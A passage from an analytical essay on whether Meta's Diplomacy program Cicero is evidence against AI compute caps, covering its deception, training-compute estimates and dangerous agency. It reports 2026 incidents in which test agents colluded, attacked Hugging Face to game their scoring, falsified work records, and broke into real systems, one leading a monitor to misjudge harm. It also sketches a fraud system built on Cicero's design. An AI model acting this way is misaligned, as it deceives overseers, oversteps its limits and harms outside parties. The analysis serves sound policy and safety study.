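Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to its plans. A separate model predicts what people would do up to the next round of moves, and the dialogue model bases its messages about the future on those predictions. Cicero's developers chose this shortcut to save time. So when Cicero agrees to a lasting non-aggression pact, it has no long-term plan that the agreement could match or contradict. The agreement is the sort of thing people say in such positions. The pact with Russia was presumably a promise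 of this kind, and the demilitarized zone may have been one too. Meta's method for keeping messages honest could do little about either.

Cicero can also mislead people by what it leaves out. In the notation above, it asks each player for the plausible moves â_i that give the highest u_j(â_i, a_j), which is the first term of the edge formula. A deceiver planning a betrayal would do the same calculation and then lie about a_j. Cicero's dialogue model receives the true a_j, but its message need not mention it. Playing France, Cicero might send England a friendly suggestion about Norway without mentioning that a French fleet is heading for the English Channel.

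The filter that stops Cicero from giving away its plans also makes deception slightly more likely. Bakhtin and colleagues compare its purpose to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. Once the filter has dropped the worst three of eight candidate messages, Cicero picks at random from the other five. If one of the eight contradicts Cicero's plan in a way that would help Cicero, and the other filters miss it, its chance of selection rises from one in eight to one in five. The filter doesn't write false messages, and its developers tuned it to act only about 15 per cent of the time, but when it acts it can favour a false message that helps Cicero over a true one that would hurt it.

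*A (Dis-)information Theory* cites Cicero's hiding of information as something that can emerge without an explicit model of the opponent. That description doesn't fit this filter, which models how the recipient will react and is the part of Cicero closest to planned deception.

A simpler explanation for the phone call is that the dialogue model learned small talk from the training games, where people chatted about their lives. Intents describe only moves, so they don't guide small talk. Cicero's developers knew about this problem and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, but the excuse about the girlfriend got through. A person who made it up would be lying, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found 27 false excuses among the human lies they sorted. But Park and colleagues themselves distinguish learned deception from the false statements that chatbots produce by accident, and the phone call looks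 much more like an accident because no part of Cicero calculated that an excuse would help.

The excuse did support the false belief that everyone in the game was human, which Meta had chosen not to correct. Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and it feared that players would treat a known program differently. In earlier games without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Meta told the league's players the truth after the experiment. The concealment was systematic and deliberate, but Meta was responsible for it, not Cicero.

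### The promise about the North Sea

Park and colleagues anticipate the defence that Cicero merely changed its mind. They reject it for the North Sea case because Cicero had already planned with Germany to betray England before it made its promise to England.

The order of events is awkward for Meta, but it doesn't prove premeditation. It would do so only if Cicero still had the German plan when it wrote to England. Since Cicero replans after every message, it could have switched to helping England and then switched back. If the two plans were about equally good, two reversals in a few minutes would be less strange in Cicero than in a person, because its planning relies on random draws and gives no weight to its earlier decisions.

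Alternatively, the planner may have kept the German plan throughout while the dialogue model wrote a promise that contradicted it. The promise would then be one of the messages, perhaps one in 110, that were false when Cicero sent them. This is the closest Cicero comes to lying, although the falsehood would have come from the planner failing to control the dialogue model, not from a tactic. The filter against leaks may also have made the promise more likely to be sent, because reassuring England helped Cicero.

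Cicero's dialogue model receives all of Cicero's conversations as input, so it had the promise to England available when it told Germany that England believed it had French support. People plotting together often say such things. The remark shows that information about England's false belief was available inside the system, but not that Cicero made the promise in order to create that belief.

We could tell which explanation is right from a record of Cicero's intents at each message, but not from the transcript alone. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling Cicero's behavior "premeditated".

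But Meta's defence is not much better. Whichever explanation is right, Cicero gave England a false assurance, let it stand and helped Germany exploit it. Few would call a person honest who kept changing plans without telling the people relying on the old ones. Together with the demilitarized zone and the pact with Russia, this case is enough to show behavioural deception. The deception arises from how Cicero's parts work together, even though the developers designed the dialogue model to report the current plan truthfully.

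### Cicero compared with human players

The 24 games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 20 of which Cicero won, can also be used to compare how often Cicero and people misled others. Two to four people played in each game, filling 69 seats in all, and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The players came from Diplomacy forums and received at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the players in Meta's league, they knew they were facing a program, though not which countries it controlled.

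Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into a formal notation for moves, then compared the promised moves with the final orders. They counted persuasion whenever a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

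| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | not applicable |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% | not applicable |

Per message, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. But Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages, averaging 205 per seat against 107 for human players, so over a whole game it broke its word about as often as a human player did. There were 130 flagged messages across Cicero's 99 seats, or about 1.3 per seat, and 98 across the 69 human seats, or about 1.4 per seat.

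Both figures are uncertain. Only about half of the messages the detector flagged really were broken commitments (a precision of 0.51), and it found about 71 per cent of the real ones. The comparison between Cicero and people holds only if the detector makes similar errors on both. It may not, because Cicero's messages are mostly about specific moves, and people's looser talk is probably harder to translate.

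The detector also checks only particular moves and looks back no further than the previous message. It missed a case where a human playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then betrayed it. It would also miss many of the broader promises that Park and colleagues collected, such as the non-aggression pact, so its low counts do not contradict their examples.

No comparable figure exists for lies, because the human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies but nobody could mark Cicero's messages in the same way. The study reports that lies to Cicero made up 3.7 per cent of all human messages and lies to other people 0.6 per cent. But people wrote to Cicero much more often than to one another, so a fairer comparison divides each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient. By that measure, about 5.3 per cent of the messages to Cicero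 were lies, compared with 2.0 per cent of those to people.

People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4 per cent of its messages, twice the rate for human senders. This probably reflects their suspicions more than Cicero's behaviour, because they were poor at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, only five were among the 45 lies those people reported telling. They also got better at identifying which players were Cicero, scoring 0.58 after the first round of moves and 0.81 by the end of the game, on a scale where 1 is perfect identification. Some may have distrusted a message simply because they thought a program had written it.

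The same problem affects the result on persuasion. Detection was more reliable here, with a precision of 0.81, and people persuaded one another about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. But a person may turn down a good suggestion because it comes from a program. Players in Meta's league didn't know about Cicero, so it may have been more persuasive there. The study shows that Cicero was weakly persuasive with people who were on their guard, but nobody has measured its persuasiveness in the same way with unsuspecting players.

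### Whether deception helped Cicero win

Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero to its overwhelming victory in the North Sea game. That is plausible, since Germany's attack on a reassured England would have served France well, but a player as strong as Cicero might have won without deceiving anyone. Testing the claim would require replaying the position with an honest Cicero, or comparing many games in which Cicero broke promises with similar games in which it kept them.

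The other evidence suggests that Cicero's success comes from its moves rather than its messages. Copies of Cicero did hardly any better with meaningful messages than with random ones, and in the games with people it won despite being less persuasive than its opponents. Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and knows what moves to make, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Goff's view that Cicero did better when it was honest also supports this, although Goff was on the team that built it.

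The claim that Cicero showed capable, deceptive strategic behaviour therefore needs rewording. Cicero's strategy was strong, and it sometimes misled people, perhaps as often in a game as a human player would. But there is no good evidence that it planned to mislead them or that it won by doing so, and its persuasion was weak where anyone has measured it. An argument against compute limits that uses Cicero as evidence has to rest mainly on its strategic planning.

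## How much training compute Cicero and other game systems used

Meta probably used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train Cicero, though the true figure could be seven times higher or lower. That is well below every proposed cap, the strictest of which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. But it is above the 10^21 FLOP at which Miotti's safeguards would begin, and quite possibly above the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

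### Adding up the parts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models, estimates undisclosed totals from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Estimating Cicero's total requires both methods, because Bakhtin and colleagues report chips and training steps for its main language models but no FLOP total.

Meta fine-tuned the dialogue model on Diplomacy messages with 256 V100 chips for 100,000 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and then adjusts its parameters. An example has up to 2,048 tokens of context and up to 512 tokens of message. The missing number is the batch size. If each chip handled one example per step, then

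256 × 100,000 × 2,560 ≈ 6.6 × 10^10 tokens

6 × (2.7 × 10^9) × (6.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The assumption of one example per chip is plausible because it implies 25.6 million examples, or about two passes through the 12.9 million messages, which is an ordinary amount of fine-tuning. With four examples per chip, the model would have gone through the messages about eight times and used four times the compute. The rule of thumb probably overstates the compute by a factor of about two, because one half of the model reads the context, the other half writes the message, and each token passes through only one of them.

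Before that, the dialogue model had learned general English as R2C2, which Shuster, Komeili and colleagues describe in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022). They trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text and 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. One pass through the text alone takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The Reddit tokens are harder to count because each example consists of a comment and the thread above it. At an average of 100 tokens each, the examples would bring the total to 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If every example filled the model's original 1,024-token limit, the total would be nearly 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

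Cicero also contains many smaller language models based on BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters. Meta trained the model that labels messages with intents on 128 V100s for 250,000 steps. Again assuming one example per chip, that took 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Three other move-prediction models used the same training procedure. Counting the 16 nonsense classifiers, the model that decides when to send a message, and the models that wrote faulty messages to train the classifiers, there were about two dozen smaller models. If each took the same compute, the total was 5 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the fine-tuning of the much larger dialogue model. A reasonable allowance for pretraining BART-large is another 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

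The policy and value network, which does the strategic evaluation, has ten blocks with about 2.5 million parameters, a thousandth as many as the dialogue model. Evaluating a position takes about half a billion operations. Training the network to imitate human moves would have taken a few times 10^18 FLOP, too little to affect the total.

Self-play took far more compute, because the network had to evaluate a huge number of positions to generate the games it learned from. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that these games used up to 448 GPUs. If they were V100s like the rest, their combined peak speed was 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per week. The real speed must have been much lower, because such a small network leaves much of a large chip idle and the chips also have to wait for CPUs to apply the game's rules. If self-play ran for three weeks at 5 per cent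 of peak speed, both of which are guesses, it would have used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The estimates add up as follows, in units of 10^21 FLOP:

| Part of the training | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of R2C2 | 0.8 | 4 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning of the dialogue model | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Pretraining of BART-large | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Training of the smaller language models | 0.4 | 4.8 | 19 |
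| Self-play | 0.3 | 5 | 81 |
| Total | 3 | 20 | 141 |

The low figures halve the language-model compute for the reason given above, leave out the Reddit data and, of the smaller models, count only the four that predict moves. The high figures assume four examples per chip and full-length Reddit examples. The self-play figures range from one week at 1 per cent of peak speed to eight weeks at 30 per cent. Self-play accounts for more than half of the gap between the low and high totals, so a record of how long those chips ran and how busy they were would narrow the estimate most. The totals exclude abandoned experiments and earlier versions of Cicero.

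The hardware limits how much compute Cicero could have used, whatever the batch sizes were. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, so 256 of them need at least 36 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, about a year to reach 10^24 and ten years to reach 10^25. For the dialogue fine-tuning alone to reach 10^24, each of the 100,000 steps would have had to take more than five minutes at full speed. Self-play on 448 chips would have needed about seven months at full speed to reach 10^24, and such a small network could not have kept the chips at full speed. Cicero was therefore below the caps even if several of the guesses in the table are badly wrong.

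It matters that a count of training compute includes the compute used to generate self-play games. Bakhtin and colleagues used 192 V100 GPUs to train the two-player version of DORA, an earlier program that learned entirely by self-play. Four of the GPUs updated the network and the other 188 generated games, so a developer who counted only the updates would leave out 98 per cent of the chips.

### Other game-playing systems

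Narrow game-playing systems vary greatly in how much training compute they use. The developers of Pluribus, a poker program, computed its basic strategy in about 12,400 processor-core hours. If each core performed about 10 billion simple operations per second, the total was less than 10^18 operations. Most of these were probably not floating-point operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the group's methods, counts integer operations for some older systems where those were more relevant, and Pluribus should be treated similarly.

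DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, is near the other end of the range. In its longest training run, it played 29 million games against itself and examined 1,600 continuations before each move. With about 200 moves per game and 34 billion operations for each evaluation by its network, the games took

(29 × 10^6) × 200 × 1,600 × (3.4 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

| System | Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
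|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Six-player poker | Less than 10^18 | Processor time |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | 3 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^23 | Sum of the parts above |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | About 2 × 10^23 | 12 agents, each on 32 Google TPU devices for 44 days, at a third of peak speed |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | About 3 × 10^23 | Self-play games |
| DipLLM | Diplomacy without messages | About 7 × 10^23 | Epoch AI's figure for its base model |

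The figures for Pluribus, AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero are rough estimates based on their training set-ups and could be several times too high or too low. Even so, the systems that used the most and least compute differ by a factor of more than 100,000. These differences have little to do with what the systems can do outside their games. AlphaGo Zero probably took more compute than Cicero, yet it can't write a sentence. Much of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to searching deeply before every move of every practice game. Diplomacy has so many possible orders that the same approach would have taken Cicero's developers too much compute.

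All these systems were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above that level in 2025, it also looked for game-playing systems and found none that reached it.

Unlike the other systems, DipLLM started as a general-purpose model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to play Diplomacy without messages. A player may have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, which makes too many combinations to choose all the orders at once. DipLLM chooses an order for one unit, adds it to the text describing the position, and then chooses the next. To create training data, Xu and colleagues had an older program, DipNet, play games, and they scored the possible moves with piKL, the planning algorithm that Cicero also uses.

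In games among a mixture of programs, none of which searched before moving, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent of the points and Cicero 20.8 per cent. Against six copies of Cicero, DipLLM averaged 16.7 per cent; an equally good player would average 14.3 per cent. These games had no messages, so the results concern only moves. The 2.7 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues list for Cicero belong to its dialogue model, which is not used in such games.

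Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data. They estimated how much data Cicero used from its GPU use, not from a count of games. The figure also leaves out the text used to train Llama 3, the model DipLLM is built on. Epoch AI estimates that training the smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, around 36 times the best guess for Cicero.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned DipLLM on training sets of up to 500 games. If each game supplied about 700 orders, and DipLLM went through them five times with up to 2,048 tokens per order, fine-tuning took on the order of 10^20 FLOP. That is about one seven-thousandth of the compute already used to train the base model. DipLLM therefore used more compute than any other system in the table if pretraining is counted, but is among the lowest if it is not. Counting pretraining makes less difference for Cicero, where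 it accounts for a little under half of the best guess.

### What Cicero had in place of compute

Diplomacy has exact rules, so a computer can quickly and accurately work out the result of any set of orders. This let Meta use self-play to make up for a shortage of human data. The human games supplied only about 100,000 final results, which Bakhtin and colleagues found too few and too noisy to show reliably how good a mid-game position is. Self-play could produce as many more as computing time allowed. In a real negotiation, a developer would first have to build a model of how the world responds to each decision, and a planner would tend to exploit that model's mistakes.

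The game also has an unambiguous score, so the network could learn from every practice game without anyone judging how well it had played.

Cicero depended on records of human games to learn what people will say and which promises they will believe, since neither can be learned from the rules or the score. About a third of these games included dialogue. If the 12.9 million messages average 50 tokens, they contain about 650 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the general text used to train R2C2. The collection is still unusually rich because it links what players said to the position they were in and the orders they then gave.

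Expert knowledge also saved compute. Diplomacy experts marked 3,267 of Cicero's messages as sensible or nonsensical so that the developers could tune and test the filters. They also wrote sample messages to set the tone for Cicero's first message of a game. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, judges preferred messages produced with these samples 73 per cent of the time. The best human players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the developers added rules that made Cicero start more conversations than it would have from its training data alone.

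Some of these design choices required almost no extra compute. The accuracy of the intent labels rose from 77 to 97 per cent. Half of that improvement came from starting with a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, and the rest came from adding invented lines of agreement and removing deceptive turns. A developer without this knowledge of the game might have tried a larger model instead.

The design of the self-play also affected Cicero's results. Meta compared Cicero's value network, whose training allowed for private coordination between players, with one from an earlier method that treated players as independent. Against six opponents who coordinated their moves, a program with Cicero's network scored 55 per cent and one with the earlier network scored 47 per cent. The gain came from fitting the training to the way people play Diplomacy, and against programs that did not coordinate,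 Cicero's network scored 22 per cent to the earlier network's 26.

Cicero also did a lot of computing during play, which does not count as training compute. In the league games, it used one machine for its conversation with each of the six other players and a seventh to update its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues describe machines with eight V100s each, so Cicero would have had 56 chips. A game had up to 16 rounds of negotiation lasting five minutes each. Over those 80 minutes, the chips could have performed at most 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Forty such games at full speed would come to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for fine-tuning the dialogue model.

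The planning behind most of Cicero's success probably accounted for only a small part of the compute it used during a game. If each of the planner's 256 rounds scores all 35 candidate sets of orders for both players, and Cicero repeats this for each of its six opponents, planning requires about 108,000 evaluations, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP. A single V100 could in principle perform these in half a second. Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message because it had to run much larger language models to predict orders, write candidate messages and check them.

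### Whether structure replaced scale

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis concluded from Cicero that progress in AI is "not all about scaling" (*What Does Meta AI’s Diplomacy-Winning Cicero Mean for AI?*, Communications of the ACM). In their view, the structure that people built into Cicero provided capabilities that other developers get from larger models and more data.

DipLLM provides a cleaner test of this than Cicero, because Xu and colleagues changed the structure while keeping the same base model. They measured its average score against six copies of DipNet:

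| How the model chooses orders | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All units at once | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning barely improved a model that had to choose all its orders at once. Splitting the decision into steps helped a great deal even without fine-tuning, and it made fine-tuning effective.

Larger size did not make up for a lack of this kind of preparation. In games that included DipLLM and several general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, DipLLM averaged 60.7 per cent, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3 per cent and GPT-4o 3.7 per cent. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50 times that of DipLLM's base model. Newer general-purpose models may do much better, but the result shows that total training compute can be a poor predictor of skill at a particular game.

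Shuster and colleagues, who built Cicero's base model, had found something similar outside games. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters access to a search engine and asked it to write about current news topics. Human judges found recent, relevant information in 15 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and no search engine. The smaller model still made false statements in 58 per cent of its answers, only slightly fewer than GPT-3's 62 per cent. Its advantage came from looking up recent information, which more training on old text could not have provided.

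Cicero does not show that scale is unimportant. Its fluent English came from the pretraining of its base language model, R2C2, on general text. Meta's simulations showed that its judgement of positions improved through self-play, which ran on hundreds of chips.

DipLLM also shows that a general model pretrained with far more compute can learn Diplomacy from far fewer examples. DipNet, which had already learned from a large collection of human games, was better when both programs had little new material to learn from. But DipLLM overtook it after fine-tuning on just 100 games, and with 500 games it was 6.7 percentage points ahead.

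Structure and scale can partly replace each other. Marcus and Davis are right that Cicero owed much of its strength to design, but its developers were designing for a game whose rules they knew completely and whose results they could check. Developers would have to redo that work for each new domain, whereas they can reuse a pretrained model.

### The scarce inputs

Compute was not what made Cicero hard to build, at least for a large company, and it would be even less of an obstacle today. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility, could perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Someone who could afford those chips would still lack the messages Cicero was trained on. The website webDiplomacy removed personal details from the messages before giving them to Meta, which allowed only the project's researchers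 to use them and said it would not release them.

DipLLM still needs human data, but less of it. Its 500 training games were simulated, but DipNet, which chose the moves, had learned from human players. The scores came from a search that needed a trained value function. Xu and colleagues could use a small training set because others had already used many games, human and simulated, to train programs that could produce good examples. DipLLM also needs no record of what people say to one another, because it never has to negotiate.

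A compute cap would not stop developers from building strong strategic systems in domains that have an exact simulator, a clear score and enough records of human behaviour. Few important activities outside games have all three. Elsewhere, one way to make up for the lack of specialized data is to pretrain a large model on general text, which a compute cap does restrict.

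## What makes an agent dangerous, and how much of it Cicero has

Cicero's low training compute is evidence against compute caps only if Cicero is the kind of system that supporters of caps want to stop. It pursues a goal and misleads people to achieve it, but it can do so only inside a board game. It has almost none of the other abilities that would let an AI system cause severe harm or resist correction.

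### What supporters of caps fear

Aguirre analyses the danger in terms of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The least problematic systems have only one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at a single game. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre thinks managing them will take major effort. The most acute risks come from systems high in all three, a combination that Aguirre in 2025 considered unique to humans.

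Cicero chooses its moves and sends its messages without anyone's approval, so it is autonomous within a game. It is also competent, but only at one task. In this it resembles a self-driving car, which Aguirre would leave under ordinary regulation and exempt from the strict liability planned for systems that are autonomous, competent and general. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one of these properties tends to increase the others, and gives the example of a very general and capable system that may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. Cicero lacks generality, however, and the example gives little reason to expect that it would gain it.

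Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classifies systems by the harm they could lead to. Barnett works at MIRI and builds on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A system counts as "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of these conditions:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that could cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it to cause such harm.
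- Someone could modify it to help develop such a system.

The definition includes systems that help build dangerous successors because a model that automated AI research could produce rapid progress without another large training run. Barnett wants governments to act before training because a finished model is hard to contain. A leading model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

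Barnett also says that a limit on training compute works only if two conditions hold. Advanced models must need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and models that developers can train below the limit must not be dangerous. A single catastrophically dangerous system below the limit would violate the second condition, so Cicero would have to be that dangerous to be a counterexample.

Cicero can't cause a catastrophe or do AI research. The conditions about modification are harder to apply, because a developer could turn almost any neural network into something else with enough further training. They make sense only if modifying the system is much easier than building a dangerous one from scratch. To turn Cicero into an AI researcher, a developer would have to replace its planner, its training data and probably its language model, leaving very little of Cicero. Barnett's plan would in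 any case permit some training runs with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains.

However, Barnett's definition does not require generality. A program that only discovered better training algorithms could be about as narrow as Cicero and still be catastrophically dangerous. Showing that Cicero is safe therefore requires looking at what it can do, not just at how narrow it is.

### Cicero's abilities, part by part

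Dangerous agency can be divided into six parts. Two of them, breadth and open-ended action, allow a system to do harm in many places. The other four help it keep operating when people try to stop it.

| Part of dangerous agency | How much Cicero has | Design fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of domains | None | The planner's network receives only the Diplomacy board, the players' positions and recent orders |
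| Open-ended action | Very little | Cicero can only submit game orders and write to the other six players |
| A model of its own situation | Almost none | Its inputs describe the game, not the program, its developers or its computers |
| Goals that persist beyond one episode | None | The value function predicts the final score of the current game |
| Ability to acquire resources | Only on the board | Supply centres allow it to build more units, but it has no means of getting money or computers |
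| Ability to improve or copy itself | None | Meta ran the training, and Cicero has no way to run code or change its networks |

A system could have one of these abilities and still be fairly harmless. Barnett discusses "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system's ability to obtain computers, copy itself to them and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett accepts that some systems with this ability might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

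Messages are the closest Cicero comes to open-ended action, because a person who reads one could in principle do anything in response. But the planner can only choose game moves, for Cicero and for the person it is writing to. It can't plan to get someone to open an account or run a program, because it has no way to represent those actions or estimate their value. Bakhtin and colleagues note that intents were too limited even to control when Cicero asked questions, explained its actions or revealed information for strategic reasons. The developers also blocked messages containing web or email addresses, to protect privacy.

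Cicero's knowledge of its situation is poor even within the game. Its training data from human games did not include when each turn began and ended, so the model that timed its messages often scheduled them too close to the deadline, or even after it. Bakhtin and colleagues ignored that model's timing and used a fixed delay of 15 seconds, or longer if Cicero was still planning. Cicero does account for the fact that the victim of an attack hasn't seen its messages to an ally. This is useful for deceiving opponents, but it gives Cicero no information about being a program that people can inspect or switch off.

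Cicero's goal lasts for one game at most. League games ended after eight game years, and Cicero had no memory of earlier games. During a game it tries to gain territory because supply centres determine the score, which Meta trained it to predict and maximize. This could look like a small version of the power-seeking that worries many writers on AI risk, but they usually worry that an AI system will seek resources nobody asked it to seek, because those resources are useful for almost any goal.

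The most serious argument for treating deception itself as the danger is that it can prevent correction. Park and colleagues fear that a system may pass tests by deceiving its testers. They also take Cicero as evidence that an AI system can learn to deceive even when its developers try to make it honest. The example reasonably suggests that honesty is hard to engineer, but the people Cicero misled were its opponents. It could not have misled its developers to avoid correction, because it had no representation of them or of what they might do to it.

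### The agents that entered outside systems in 2026

General-purpose agents are built around a large language model and can carry out many steps of a computer task without supervision. In 2026, some broke into other organizations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. These incidents show what an agent can do with the parts Cicero lacks.

In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such a test, intending each to work alone. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They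 seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and they went ahead even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agent that started the message board shared its research with a newer agent that had the same task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it did this as its computing budget was running out, and the newer agent had more resources. The newer agent then organized hundreds of others. The project could therefore continue after the first agent stopped, although the aim was still to pass the test. OpenAI had launched both agents, so the first had not copied itself.

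In September, Anthropic described four incidents involving its Claude models. The models had to find secret information on a target machine, and Anthropic had explained in July that the exercise prescribed no method. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they entered real organizations' systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model, Claude Mythos 5, needed a phone number to register an email address and tried to find money to pay for it. When that failed, it found a free alternative and eventually got into a security company's database.

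The Claude models also reasoned about where they were, though often badly. One tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped the attack after correcting this mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model stopped taking harmful actions only when the evidence was unambiguous.

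Some of these incidents involved deception that could have misled people, including those responsible for oversight. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal anything in its incidents. But when it tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. Other monitors caught the behaviour. These cases are much more relevant to the worry about correction than Cicero's false promise to England is.

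The contrast with Cicero helps to separate deception from the abilities that let a system do harm. The 2026 agents could work with unfamiliar software, try many approaches, look for resources and carry on for hours after a setback. Cicero would have done nothing similar if someone had connected it to the internet by mistake, because it can only produce game orders and messages to other players.

But the contrast can't show that training compute made the difference. Aguirre put the compute used for leading general-purpose models in early 2025 at about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, 500 to 5,000 times the best guess for Cicero. The 2026 agents presumably needed at least as much. They also had different training data, were given tools for using computers and were instructed to break into something, and the Claude models ran without the safeguards Anthropic normally applies. Testing the effect of compute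 would require giving the same tools and tasks to general-purpose models trained with different amounts of it.

The incidents also don't show dangerous agency in its full form. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and it believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the break-ins. METR's account of motives is somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. The incidents are still good evidence that breadth and open-ended action can lead an agent to cause real harm while pursuing an assigned task, even if it has no wish to escape or survive.

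### A fraud system built on Cicero's plan

A narrow system can be harmful without general agency. Cicero's developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, name "defrauding a conversational partner of money" as a possible misuse of goal-directed dialogue and call for more research on preventing misuse before anyone deploys the technology in the real world.

Suppose a criminal group built a system that, like Cicero, paired a planner with a language model. The planner would estimate how a person was likely to respond to different approaches, and the language model would write the messages. The system would be scored on money received instead of supply centres. Cicero's developers tied its messages to its real plans partly to keep them honest, but the criminals would have no reason to keep that design choice.

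Such a system would be harder to build than Cicero in some ways, since conversations with strangers have no exact rules to simulate and the builders would need records of what worked. But it could succeed while being much worse at its task than Cicero, because a fraudster can lose most targets and still make a profit, while a Diplomacy player has to keep the cooperation of people who will meet again next turn.

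People can learn to recognize a program like Cicero, but that offers limited protection. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players who knew that some opponents were Cicero were fairly good at identifying it in their first game and got better in later ones. The players in Meta's league had no such warning. Of Cicero's 82 opponents there, Bakhtin and colleagues report only one who said, after a game, that one of its accounts might be a bot. Fraud victims would usually have no warning either.

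This supports the weak conclusion that compute limits miss some harmful narrow systems. A fraud system that needed about as much training compute as Cicero would be well below every proposed cap, and its victims would still lose money. The case is hypothetical, but it doesn't depend on an improbable advance in AI.

Some narrow systems could do far more harm than Cicero. Aguirre suggests stricter regulation for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive, meaning that it only provides information. If such a system gave someone the means to cause a catastrophe, it could also meet Barnett's definition, which does not require the system to act on its own. Such a system below the cap would be a much stronger counterexample to Barnett's plan than Cicero is. However, its danger would come from its knowledge of viruses, and it would not need to deceive anyone or plan against them.

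The fraud system does not support the strong conclusion that compute limits fail to block dangerous agency. It would have no aims outside its conversations, and it would depend on its operators to spend the money it collected or move it to another computer. The operators and the program together would make a complete agent, which is why the harm would be real, but the police could end the fraud by arresting the operators and seizing their machines. Supporters of caps most fear systems that could carry on without any operators and resist attempts to stop them.

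A general-purpose agent might also use a narrow negotiator as one of its tools. Aguirre notes that components that are each far from general intelligence can together form a highly general and capable system, and proposes building such combinations under strict human control. Without that control, a persuasive component could make an already capable agent more dangerous. The agent would still need something to decide whom to persuade, why, and what to do next. Cicero's planner can't make those decisions outside Diplomacy, so the strong conclusion would need evidence that a general-purpose model trained below the cap could.

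## Whether skill at one strategic game carries over to other tasks

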